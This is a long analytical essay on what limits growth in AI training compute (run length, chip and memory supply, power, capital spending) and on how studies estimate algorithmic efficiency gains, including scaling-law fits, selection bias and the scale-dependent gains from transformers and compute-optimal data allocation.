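Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed release date. An earlier start gives more training time, but it also means training with older chips and older methods. Epoch AI's calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, which together make 4.05-fold. For a run of T years, effective compute on the release date is then proportional to

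T × 4.05^(−T)

This is largest when T = 1/ln(4.05) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A longer run would produce a worse model than one started later with better chips and methods. The best length would be 12 months if algorithmic efficiency doubled each year, and less than 6 months if it grew sixfold each year.

On current trends, frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027 (Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval is August 2025 to September 2029). If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

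### Chips and memory

Chip supply is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations.

The largest training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while because leading developers are taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, which is about fourfold growth each year. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the combined share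 of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15 to 20 per cent at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 per cent and kept growing fourfold a year while the total tripled, they would hold about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

Developers could also give more of their own chips to the final training run. OpenAI used about half its 2025 compute to serve users and the other half for research and development. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, based on the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, found that final training runs account for a minority of research and development spending. The rest goes to experiment compute and other research, so a larger final run leaves less for finding better methods.

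High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, not the processors themselves, limited the supply of AI chips in 2025, according to the same list. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor, and advanced packaging joins the memory and processor into one unit. Manufacturers can expand both, but new production lines take time. Output was still rising quickly in late 2026. The total computing power of Google's own AI chips shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

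Scarcity nevertheless raised prices. The cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, even though chips on sale offered more performance per dollar than a year earlier. When supply is that tight, some extra spending raises prices instead of buying more computation. Late deliveries of computing capacity by outside suppliers also held back spending, leading Microsoft to cut its planned 2026 capital spending by $5 billion in October (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

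### Electric power

OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Over those two years, power rose 9.5-fold and computing capacity 17-fold, so capacity per watt grew by about a third a year. Even with that improvement, sustaining the current fivefold annual growth in training compute would require power to grow about 3.7-fold a year (5/1.34) if run lengths stayed constant.

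On that path, if a training run used one gigawatt in 2026, its successor in 2030 would use about 190 gigawatts. The whole United States uses around 500 gigawatts on average. In the past, power use has grown more slowly. A dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, summarised by Human Progress, shows that the power needs of the leading machines doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. If they kept doubling, the largest machine would need 9 gigawatts in 2030. With the same improvement per watt, the largest machine's computing power would grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

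The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has recently grown faster than this, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or increasing by a factor of 3.3 a year, according to Epoch AI. Known plans would mean slower growth. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which is about 2.5 times the present capacity of Colossus 2 but around 60 per cent of what the seven-month trend implies for that date. Another site could be larger by then, but only if work on it has already started, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

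Developers can spread a training run across several data centres, though this takes extra communication and engineering. The limit then becomes the power available across a region or a country. Figures for a single site therefore overstate the technical obstacle. Bengio and colleagues list energy and data among the bottlenecks that could plausibly slow AI progress before 2030.

### Money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald totals their plans for the full year at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. The analyst firm TrendForce puts 2026 spending by nine American and Chinese cloud companies at $957 billion, up 106 per cent, and forecasts more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.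 These totals include some spending unrelated to AI.

The companies can no longer pay for all of this from their own income. Google, Meta and Amazon each spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter. Google's free cash flow fell from $24.5 billion to minus $9.1 billion in a year, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. In one day after the results, the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value.

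Demand for the capacity remains strong, however. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled over the same year, and the company has more customers for its data centres than it can serve. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies will spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 and run $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Investors would have to cover that gap, so further growth depends on how much profit they expect.

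That dependence could slow growth well before the money runs out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing uncertain returns will expand in steps, waiting to see what one generation of data centres earns before they pay for the next. Larger projects take longer to complete, which lengthens each step. Spending in 2026 is some evidence against an early slowdown, but it came before the market reacted sharply to the third-quarter results.

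### When spending reaches a ceiling

However confident investors are, AI spending cannot outgrow the world economy for long. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Suppose the share is exactly 1 per cent, spending grows by 70 per cent a year, as the largest cloud companies' capital spending did in 2025, and world output grows by 5 per cent a year including inflation. The share then rises by a factor of 1.70/1.05 = 1.62 each year. The time it takes to reach 5 per cent is

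ln(5)/ln(1.62) ≈ 3.3 years

which means late 2029 or early 2030. Five per cent is a large amount for one technology, around a fifth of everything the world invests in buildings, machines and infrastructure. The choice of ceiling matters less than it may seem, because exponential growth covers the distance between plausible ceilings quickly.

| Annual growth in AI spending | Years to 2% of world output | Years to 5% | Years to 10% |
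|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.2 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

If spending kept growing at the 60 per cent rate that TrendForce forecasts for 2027, it would reach the 5 per cent mark in 3.8 years. Slower growth in spending postpones the ceiling, but compute also grows more slowly in the meantime.

Once spending on compute is a constant share of economic output, the computing power bought each year can grow only through economic growth and better hardware. With 3 per cent real economic growth and the recent 49 per cent annual gain in performance per dollar, it would grow about 1.5 times a year (1.03 × 1.49). A tenfold increase would then take more than five years, compared with 17 months at the fivefold annual rate. Any capability that depends on more compute would arrive correspondingly later.

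The ceiling would rise if AI made the world economy grow much faster. Epoch AI considers this the only way to sustain fourfold annual growth in training compute once the leading developers use most of the world's chips. At the current rate of hardware improvement, that growth would require spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year, which would take it from 1 to 5 per cent of world output in well under two years.

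Even without such a boom, training compute does not have to slow as abruptly as chip purchases. Chips bought in earlier years keep working, so the total stock can keep growing even if annual spending is flat. The largest training run also still uses only a small fraction of the world's chips for a few months, so a developer that cut back on serving users or on experiments could make several more large jumps in training compute with existing hardware.

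## How fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and how it is measured

If growth in training compute slows, progress will depend more on how much developers get from each FLOP. Published estimates mostly agree that algorithmic efficiency has improved quickly, but they range from a 1.7-fold to a 16-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given result. Nearly all the estimates use one of two methods. One tracks how the minimum compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance changes over time. The other fits a scaling law with a time trend to many models at once.

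### The least compute that reaches a fixed level

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the first method to image recognition. Their reference was AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning in 2012. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of test images. Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks from public code until each one matched that accuracy, and calculated the compute used so far:

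FLOP per image × images per pass through the data × number of passes

The most efficient network of 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 1/44 of AlexNet's compute. It made 1/22 as many passes through the images, with half the operations in each. GoogLeNet, an earlier record holder, made 1/11 as many passes as AlexNet but performed about 2.6 times as many operations in each, for a 4.3-fold gain overall. The 44-fold gain over seven years means efficiency doubled about every 16 months, or grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. Over the same period, Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain.

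These figures are sensitive to small choices in training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have made the measured gain 30-fold. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls the size of parameter adjustments, the measured efficiency of later networks often rose two to four times, with little effect on their final accuracy. Progress also varied between tasks. In translation, Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with one sixty-first of the compute, a result that Ho and colleagues cite as a gain of 3.9 times a year.

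The level of performance matters even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how quickly algorithmic progress halved the compute needed to reach each of five levels of ImageNet accuracy, this time counting only a network's first guess.

| Accuracy required | Time for required compute to halve | Equivalent gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
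| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.7 months | about 250,000× |

An old method can reach an easy level of performance with a little extra compute, so newer methods appear to save little. At a hard level, the old method may need an enormous amount of compute or may never succeed. The last figure in the table is also close to the best accuracy of the time, so the trend must be estimated from few models over a short period.

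The choice of accuracy level does not fully explain the gap between the two estimates. Near AlexNet's level, where the first guess is right about 63 per cent of the time, the table implies a halving time of less than eight months, about half of Hernandez and Brown's figure. The two studies also used different evidence. Erdil and Besiroglu took results from the original papers, and they suspect that retraining old networks with modern software makes past progress look smaller.

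For language models, Ho and colleagues used the fixed-level method to check their main results. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months. The halving time was 6.9 months for Gopher and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, another early language model.

### A scaling law with a time trend

The second method uses models at all levels of performance. Ho and colleagues began with the scaling law for parameters, N, and training tokens, D, and assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token more valuable by a constant percentage every year. With t as the number of years since a reference date, their formula has the form

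loss = (A/N^a)·e^(−m·t) + (B/D^b)·e^(−n·t)

They fitted the formula to 231 language models tested on text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a collection long used to test language software. The exponents a and b describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow, while m and n describe how it falls over time at a constant size. The formula omits the irreducible loss, which they could not estimate well from these data.

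Each year of progress multiplies the data term by e^(−n). To achieve the same reduction with the old methods, a developer would have to multiply the training data by e^(n/b). The same reasoning applies to parameters. The fit gave a = 0.068, m = 0.004, b = 0.040 and n = 0.036, so the yearly gains are

- for parameters: e^(0.004/0.068) ≈ 1.06
- for data: e^(0.036/0.040) ≈ 2.46

Training compute is proportional to N × D, so with physical compute held constant, effective compute grew by a factor of about 1.06 × 2.46 = 2.6 a year, doubling every 8.7 months. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on random resamples of the data, the median doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

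The separate figures for parameters and data are much less reliable than their product. Neither time trend is statistically different from zero. In fits where the estimated improvement in the use of parameters was smaller, the estimated improvement in the use of data was larger, so the errors largely cancelled in the combined rate.

The form of the equation adds more uncertainty. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions, and the ten that best predicted held-out data gave a median doubling time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. That interval corresponds to efficiency growing between 1.6-fold and 256-fold per year. The 22,000-fold efficiency gain for 2014 to 2023 comes from extrapolating the central trend over the whole period. No comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, probably because nobody in 2014 trained a language model large enough for such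 a comparison.

Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier applied a similar method to images. Their formula multiplies a term for compute by a term for data, and both terms improve with time. They found that algorithmic progress doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. A nine-month doubling time is equivalent to a 2.5-fold increase each year.

### How the studies assigned shares

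Both studies then used Shapley values to divide the improvement among the drivers. A fitted formula can predict the performance of systems that nobody built, such as one with the methods of 2012 and the compute of 2021. The researchers started with an old model and replaced its date (which represents the quality of its methods), compute and data with those of a newer model, one at a time, noting how much the predicted performance improved at each step. Each driver's share is its average contribution over all six possible orders of replacement.

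The table gives some of the results. The second column of figures refers to compute for the image models and to parameter count for the language models.

| Old and new models | Better methods | More compute or parameters | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| Images: AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| Images: ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |
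| Language: recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 41% | 13% | 47% |
| Language: transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 5% | 49% | 46% |
| Language: transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 7% | 57% | 36% |

In its summary of the image results, Epoch AI attributes roughly 45 per cent of progress to compute, 45 per cent to algorithms and 10 per cent to data. For language, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 per cent of progress to compute, which here includes larger models and larger datasets, since both require more operations.

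Better methods accounted for a smaller share of progress over time in both fields. Ho and colleagues think faster growth in compute investment is a more likely explanation than slower improvement in methods. When they compared progress before and after various dates, they found no clear slowdown after the transformer appeared.

Shapley values are calculated from the fitted formula and add no evidence beyond it. If the formula wrongly attributes the effect of better methods to larger models, averaging over every order in which the factors could be added doesn't correct the error.

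### Combining many tests

Most AI benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so few can track progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Its statistical model assigns a capability to each AI model and a difficulty to each benchmark. The expected score is 50 per cent when the two are equal, approaching 100 as capability exceeds difficulty and 0 as it falls below. Because many AI models were tested on several benchmarks, the method can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

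The next step relates capability to training compute:

capability = k·ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute improves capability, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. Models within a generation share the same methods and data, so differences in capability should reflect compute. On average, k was 0.168. They then calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. Matching a year of this progress with the old methods would take about six times the compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

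This result depends heavily on k, which the researchers estimated from only twelve models. Llama 2 gave a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of 4 times, while Llama 3.1 gave a k of 0.12 and a yearly gain of 20 times. The researchers could not explain the difference. Across all three generations, their estimates of the yearly gain range from 1 to 50 times.

On the same scale, the most capable models gained 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With constant compute, better methods and data would have added about 0.3 units a year, slightly more than half of the total gain. This share is larger than the Shapley value estimate for language models up to 2021. But the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or from less than a fifth of the total gain to about nine-tenths.

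### Why the estimates differ

Some of the highest estimates come from again measuring progress at fixed levels of performance. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, including a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher. Scher's median estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls 16-fold each year. Scher's best guess, after weighing other evidence, is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

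The table converts the main estimates to yearly factors. A doubling time of T months is equivalent to 2^(12/T) times a year.

| Study | Measure of performance | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7× | Not stated |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on images | 2.5× | 1.4–10× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× (95%) |
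| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 tests combined | 6× | 1–50× (range) |
| Scher, cited by Epoch AI | Fixed levels of capability | 16× | 2–200× (80%, around a guess of 20×) |

The intervals are uncertain too. A recalculation with updated data, also listed in Ho's essay, widened the 2024 study's interval to between a 1.5-fold and a 64-fold improvement per year.

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between catching up and advancing the frontier. Scher's estimate describes how quickly the compute needed to match an existing result falls. Later developers know that the result is possible, and they can sometimes train on the outputs of the model they want to match, which is called distillation. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP. Distillation may let a much smaller run approach the resulting model's abilities, but it does not let another run of 10^25 FLOP surpass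 them. Catch-up rates therefore matter most for how quickly capabilities spread, and they may overstate how quickly better methods advance the best models.

The Rosetta Stone study excluded known distilled models from its main estimate for this reason, although developers do not always disclose distillation. Including them changed the result only slightly, to about 5× a year. It made more difference whether the frontier was defined as the most capable models or as those with the best methods for their compute. Using the second definition, Ho and colleagues found a gain of about 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

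The measured gain may also depend on the direction of the comparison. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* distinguishes how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match 2024 methods from how much less compute 2024 methods would need to match 2020 methods. These two factors are equal only if the newer methods have the same advantage at both levels of performance.

The studies also cover different stages of training. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, by design. Recent test scores also reflect post-training, but public compute figures often leave that stage out, so a reasoning model can appear to have reached its score with less training compute than it used. Its score may also depend on extra inference compute, which none of these training totals include.

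Tests can also mislead if developers tune models for popular benchmarks. Scores then rise faster than usefulness in other work, which inflates the estimated gain in efficiency. Ho thinks the estimates need only a modest reduction, because models generalise beyond the tests to some extent, but he has no precise correction.

Individual models can also distort fixed-level estimates. At one level in Scher's results, the required compute appears to fall 30,000-fold in a year. In a more extreme example from Ho's essay, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. The gap between the two models probably reflects differences between OpenAI and xAI more than a month of progress.

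### Differences between laboratories

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that differences in efficiency between laboratories can also bias the fitted scaling laws. The 2024 formula gives every laboratory the same efficiency on a given date. But some laboratories have better methods than others, and laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how well their methods work.

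Suppose laboratories with the largest datasets also have the best methods. Their models perform well for both reasons, but the formula counts the whole difference as an effect of data. This makes the estimate of b, the exponent for data, too high, and because the yearly gain depends on n/b, the rate of algorithmic progress is underestimated.

The bias can also run the other way. A laboratory with excellent methods may produce the leading model with a modest dataset, while a rival uses more data to make up for weaker methods. The fitted b is then too low, and progress looks faster than it was. Whitfill sees no clear reason to expect one pattern over the other. In a simulation with true progress of 45 per cent a year, the estimate fell to 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and rose to 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how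 much the simulation assumes laboratories differ.

One piece of evidence suggests the 2024 estimate is too high. Experiments that hold methods constant, including those behind Chinchilla, give a data exponent of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. If 0.37 is right and the time trend is unchanged, efficiency grows at only about a ninth of the estimated exponential rate. In the worked example, the yearly gain from better use of data would be e^(0.036/0.37), or 1.1 times instead of 2.46 times. Efficiency would then double in roughly six years instead of eight or nine months.

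Whitfill presents the ninefold reduction only as a first pass, because the exponents may differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues point out that most models in their data used between about 4×10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, which makes it hard to tell a high exponent from a low one. Leaving out a term for irreducible loss could also have lowered the exponent, but they got similar values when they included it. Neither point shows that the original rate is right, and if the data cannot determine the exponent, the yearly gain is uncertain too.

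Two other results make a rate as low as 1.1 times a year less plausible. The Rosetta Stone study estimated the value of compute within groups of models that share the same methods, which removes much of this bias from k, and still found a gain of about 6 times. The regression by Mertens and colleagues, which allowed each company its own level of efficiency, found a shared gain of 7.5 times between the first and last periods, or about 3.5 times a year. But their result for the ten major developers works out at only about 1.6 times a year, and errors in the underlying compute figures make both rates uncertain.

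A related problem would remain even if all laboratories had equally good methods. Gundlach and colleagues argue that measured progress may follow the growth of compute more closely than the passage of time. As compute grows, the gains from a single improvement that helps more at larger scales look like a steady stream of new inventions, and a formula with a time trend cannot separate the two. This matters for forecasts because, if such improvements explain most of the gains, slower growth in compute would also slow the measured growth in efficiency.

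### A best guess and its range

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho accepts much of the criticism of his own study and calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks efficiency probably improves severalfold each year, because different methods, results for images, and figures from AI companies all suggest rapid progress. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute. The newer model scores far higher on a broad test of academic knowledge, which suggests that efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

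The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the studies rely on similar public estimates of compute and several share authors. The comparison of the two OpenAI models avoids differences between companies, but it covers only one test.

Ho's best guess for all stages of training is a tenfold efficiency gain per year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 times. He stresses that this is a personal judgement that might change from day to day. He also finds the central figure hard to reconcile with the fairly similar architectures of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, because it would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency over the nearly six years between them. He suspects that better data and a few inventions that work best at large scale explain much of the gap.

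The range is too wide to settle the relative importance of methods and compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, Ho's central estimate implies that better methods and data account for 59 per cent of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their share would be 30 per cent if they raised efficiency twofold a year, and 71 per cent if they raised it fiftyfold.

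## Which algorithmic changes produced the gains

Ho suspects that a few inventions that work best at large scale explain much of the measured growth in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by ablating changes that language-model developers adopted between 2012 and 2023. They then measured how the gain from the largest change, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, varies with compute. They conclude that two changes account for most of the progress they can explain, and that both improve efficiency far more in large training runs than in small ones.

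### Small gains from most changes

Gundlach and colleagues ran the ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In each ablation, they replaced a component with an older alternative and tried several learning rates, which control how far each training step adjusts the parameters. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

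| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block of layers instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

Normalisation rescales the numbers that pass between layers, which keeps training stable. The optimiser is the rule for adjusting the model's parameters based on its errors. Position encoding adds information about the order of the tokens, which attention would not otherwise use. An activation function is a simple non-linear step inside a layer.

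When measured separately, the gains from four refinements to the original transformer imply a combined gain of 3.55 times, but a transformer with all four older components needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. Because the components are suited to one another, removing them one at a time exaggerates what each contributed.

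Even including the switch from LSTMs, the tested changes gave less than a tenfold gain at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other studies that the changes they did not test, such as mixture-of-experts, add less than another factor of ten. Known inventions therefore account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, while Ho and colleagues inferred a 22,000-fold gain from historical models.

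### How a gain grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gain at larger scales. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

- LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7·C^(−0.067)
- modern transformer: reducible loss = 86.2·C^(−0.093)

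The transformer's larger coefficient is a disadvantage at very low compute, but its larger exponent makes its loss fall faster as compute rises. The efficiency gain follows from these numbers. Let the old method have a reducible loss of A·C^(−a) and the new one B·C^(−b), with b greater than a. If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with some smaller amount C′, where

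B·C′^(−b) = A·C^(−a)

Solving for C′ gives (B/A)^(1/b)·C^(a/b). The gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/b)·C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. Here a/b is 0.72, so the gain is about 0.00024·C^0.28. For LSTMs trained with two different amounts of compute, it comes to

- at 10^17 FLOP: about 14 times
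- at 10^23 FLOP: about 650 times

A transformer needs about 7×10^15 FLOP to match the smaller LSTM and 1.5×10^20 to match the larger one. Every tenfold rise in compute multiplies the gain from switching to a transformer by 1.9, although neither method has changed. By the formula, the two break even near 10^13 FLOP, and the LSTM would be the better choice below that.

The comparison can also start from the transformer's compute and ask how much an LSTM would need to match it. With C as the new method's compute, the gain is

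(A/B)^(1/a)·C^(b/a − 1)

This version grows faster, about 2.4-fold for each tenfold rise in compute, because the LSTM's curve is flatter, so closing the gap takes more compute.

### Rebalancing model size and data

The other large gain came from correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model and little on more text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. According to later work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the 2020 study went wrong because it used small models, left some parameters out of its count and kept one part of the learning-rate schedule at a constant length.

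Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the mistake instead of measuring it. They took the Chinchilla formula for loss as correct and inserted the model and data sizes that Kaplan's advice implies:

- parameters: 3.6×10^(−6)·C^0.73
- tokens: 4.6×10^4·C^0.27

They then calculated how much compute the best split would need to reach the same loss. The table gives the result with the Chinchilla study's own constants, which they used, and with the constants Besiroglu and colleagues later refitted.

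| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's parameters | Kaplan's tokens | Gain, original constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.27 billion | 6.2 billion | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 10^22 | 41 billion | 40 billion | 3.4× | 2.2× |
| 10^23 | 222 billion | 75 billion | 7.3× | 3.9× |
| 10^24 | 1,190 billion | 139 billion | 18× | 7.8× |

The two recommendations agree near 10^19 FLOP, so the mistake wasted almost no compute until training runs became much larger. The gain from correcting it also depends on scale, but not because a new method made the scaling curve steeper. A developer who had never followed Kaplan's advice would have gained nothing from the correction. The refitted constants roughly halve the gain at the larger scales, so its size is less certain than its direction.

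### The reconstructed total

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues combine the 352-fold gain from the switch from LSTMs to early transformers with a 3.7-fold gain from the rebalancing. Everything else they include adds a factor of about 2.6, for a total of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the two large changes account for

ln(352 × 3.7)/ln(3,360) ≈ 88 per cent

The remaining factor is close to what the measured 1.33-fold gain from later refinements would give in combination with a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts.

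The first version of the study, from November 2025, gave larger totals of 6,930 times for 2023 and 21,400 times for 2025, and attributed 91 per cent of the 2025 figure to the same two changes. These numbers still appear in commentary, including a summary by MIT FutureTech (the laboratory behind the study) and *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought. The share attributed to the two changes looks more reliable than the totals, because it hardly moved between versions while the total for 2023 fell by half.

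Transformers were already far more efficient than LSTMs at the compute levels of 2017. With the current coefficients for the early transformer, the gain over an LSTM at 10^18 FLOP is about 62 times, and the remaining changes raise it to about 160 times. This combined gain is 62 per cent of the 2023 total on a logarithmic scale. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, a little over a third of the measured gain would have been missing, so the 88 per cent is not the share of progress that growth in compute produced.

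Forethought made a similar calculation from the first version's figures and found a 155-fold gain at constant compute from 2017 to 2025, which lengthens the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. Nearly all of that gain came from the switch to transformers. On these figures, a developer who already had a transformer in 2018 and never got more compute would have gained only about 2.6-fold from all later algorithmic changes.

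### Why the rate depends on the reference

A gain that grows with compute has no yearly rate of its own. Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 63 per cent a year against LSTMs falls to zero against dense transformers, in which every parameter is active for every token. The formula shows where the 63 per cent comes from if compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as they assume. Against an LSTM, the gain grows in proportion to C^0.33 for the early transformer and C^0.39 for the modern one, so it rises each year by

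- early transformer: 4.2^0.33 ≈ 1.60 times
- modern transformer: 4.2^0.39 ≈ 1.75 times

Efficiency measured against an LSTM would have kept rising at this pace even if researchers had invented nothing after 2022 and developers had only bought more chips. When the baseline is a transformer with Kaplan's split of model size and data, the rate of improvement changes with scale, from zero near 10^19 FLOP to about 60 per cent a year between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP.

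None of these rates is wrong, but they measure different things. The rate against an LSTM measures how much the field has improved on the methods of 2012. A forecaster usually wants to know how much better next year's methods will be than this year's, and that improvement could be close to zero even after a long record of rapid progress against an old reference.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

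These estimates all come from experiments on small models. The coefficients reproduce the headline factors at about 10^22 FLOP, the training compute that the trend among notable models implies for 2023, but GPT-4 used perhaps 2,000 times as much. An LSTM would need more than 10^25 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10^22, about eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM in the experiment used.

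Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Without that restriction, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times, but the curves no longer matched the measured losses. The two large changes accounted for most of the gain in every variant.

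A 25 per cent change in that difference is only 0.0065. In a comparable study, Porian and colleagues found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106 for transformers alone. Differences in data would probably move both architectures' exponents together, so this spread isn't a direct measure of the error in the difference between them. It does suggest that the real uncertainty in each exponent is larger than the statistical errors of 0.001 or less that Gundlach and colleagues report.

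The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each architecture and improved the LSTM by removing dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. But most other settings came from a 2017 recipe for a model with 10 million parameters. They used a single layer at every size because two layers did worse in their tests, but nobody knows whether one would remain best in an LSTM ten thousand times larger. Training also carried error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, which limits what an LSTM can learn about distant words. However, the passages were only 128 tokens long, and transformers benefit most from long passages. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap considerably.

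The gain from later refinements to the transformer may depend more on scale than the reconstruction assumes. The exponent is 0.089 for the early transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues treat this difference as negligible, but if it persisted, it would raise the gain by about 10 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute, or by a factor of 1.8 over six orders of magnitude.

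The experiments don't cover improvements in training data or any post-training. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning varies with compute. Better data could explain part of the 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000, and so could an error in the larger figure, given Whitfill's criticism of the method behind it. Even a perfect match between the two totals would therefore have been weak evidence for either.

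### Changes that work at small scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted a different list of inventions by whether their benefits depend on scale. From published comparisons, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 times for the transformer, 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts and about 5 to 7 times for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. They classified all three as dependent on scale. Rotary position encoding and layer normalisation, which they classified as useful at any scale, gave gains of about 1.7 times each.

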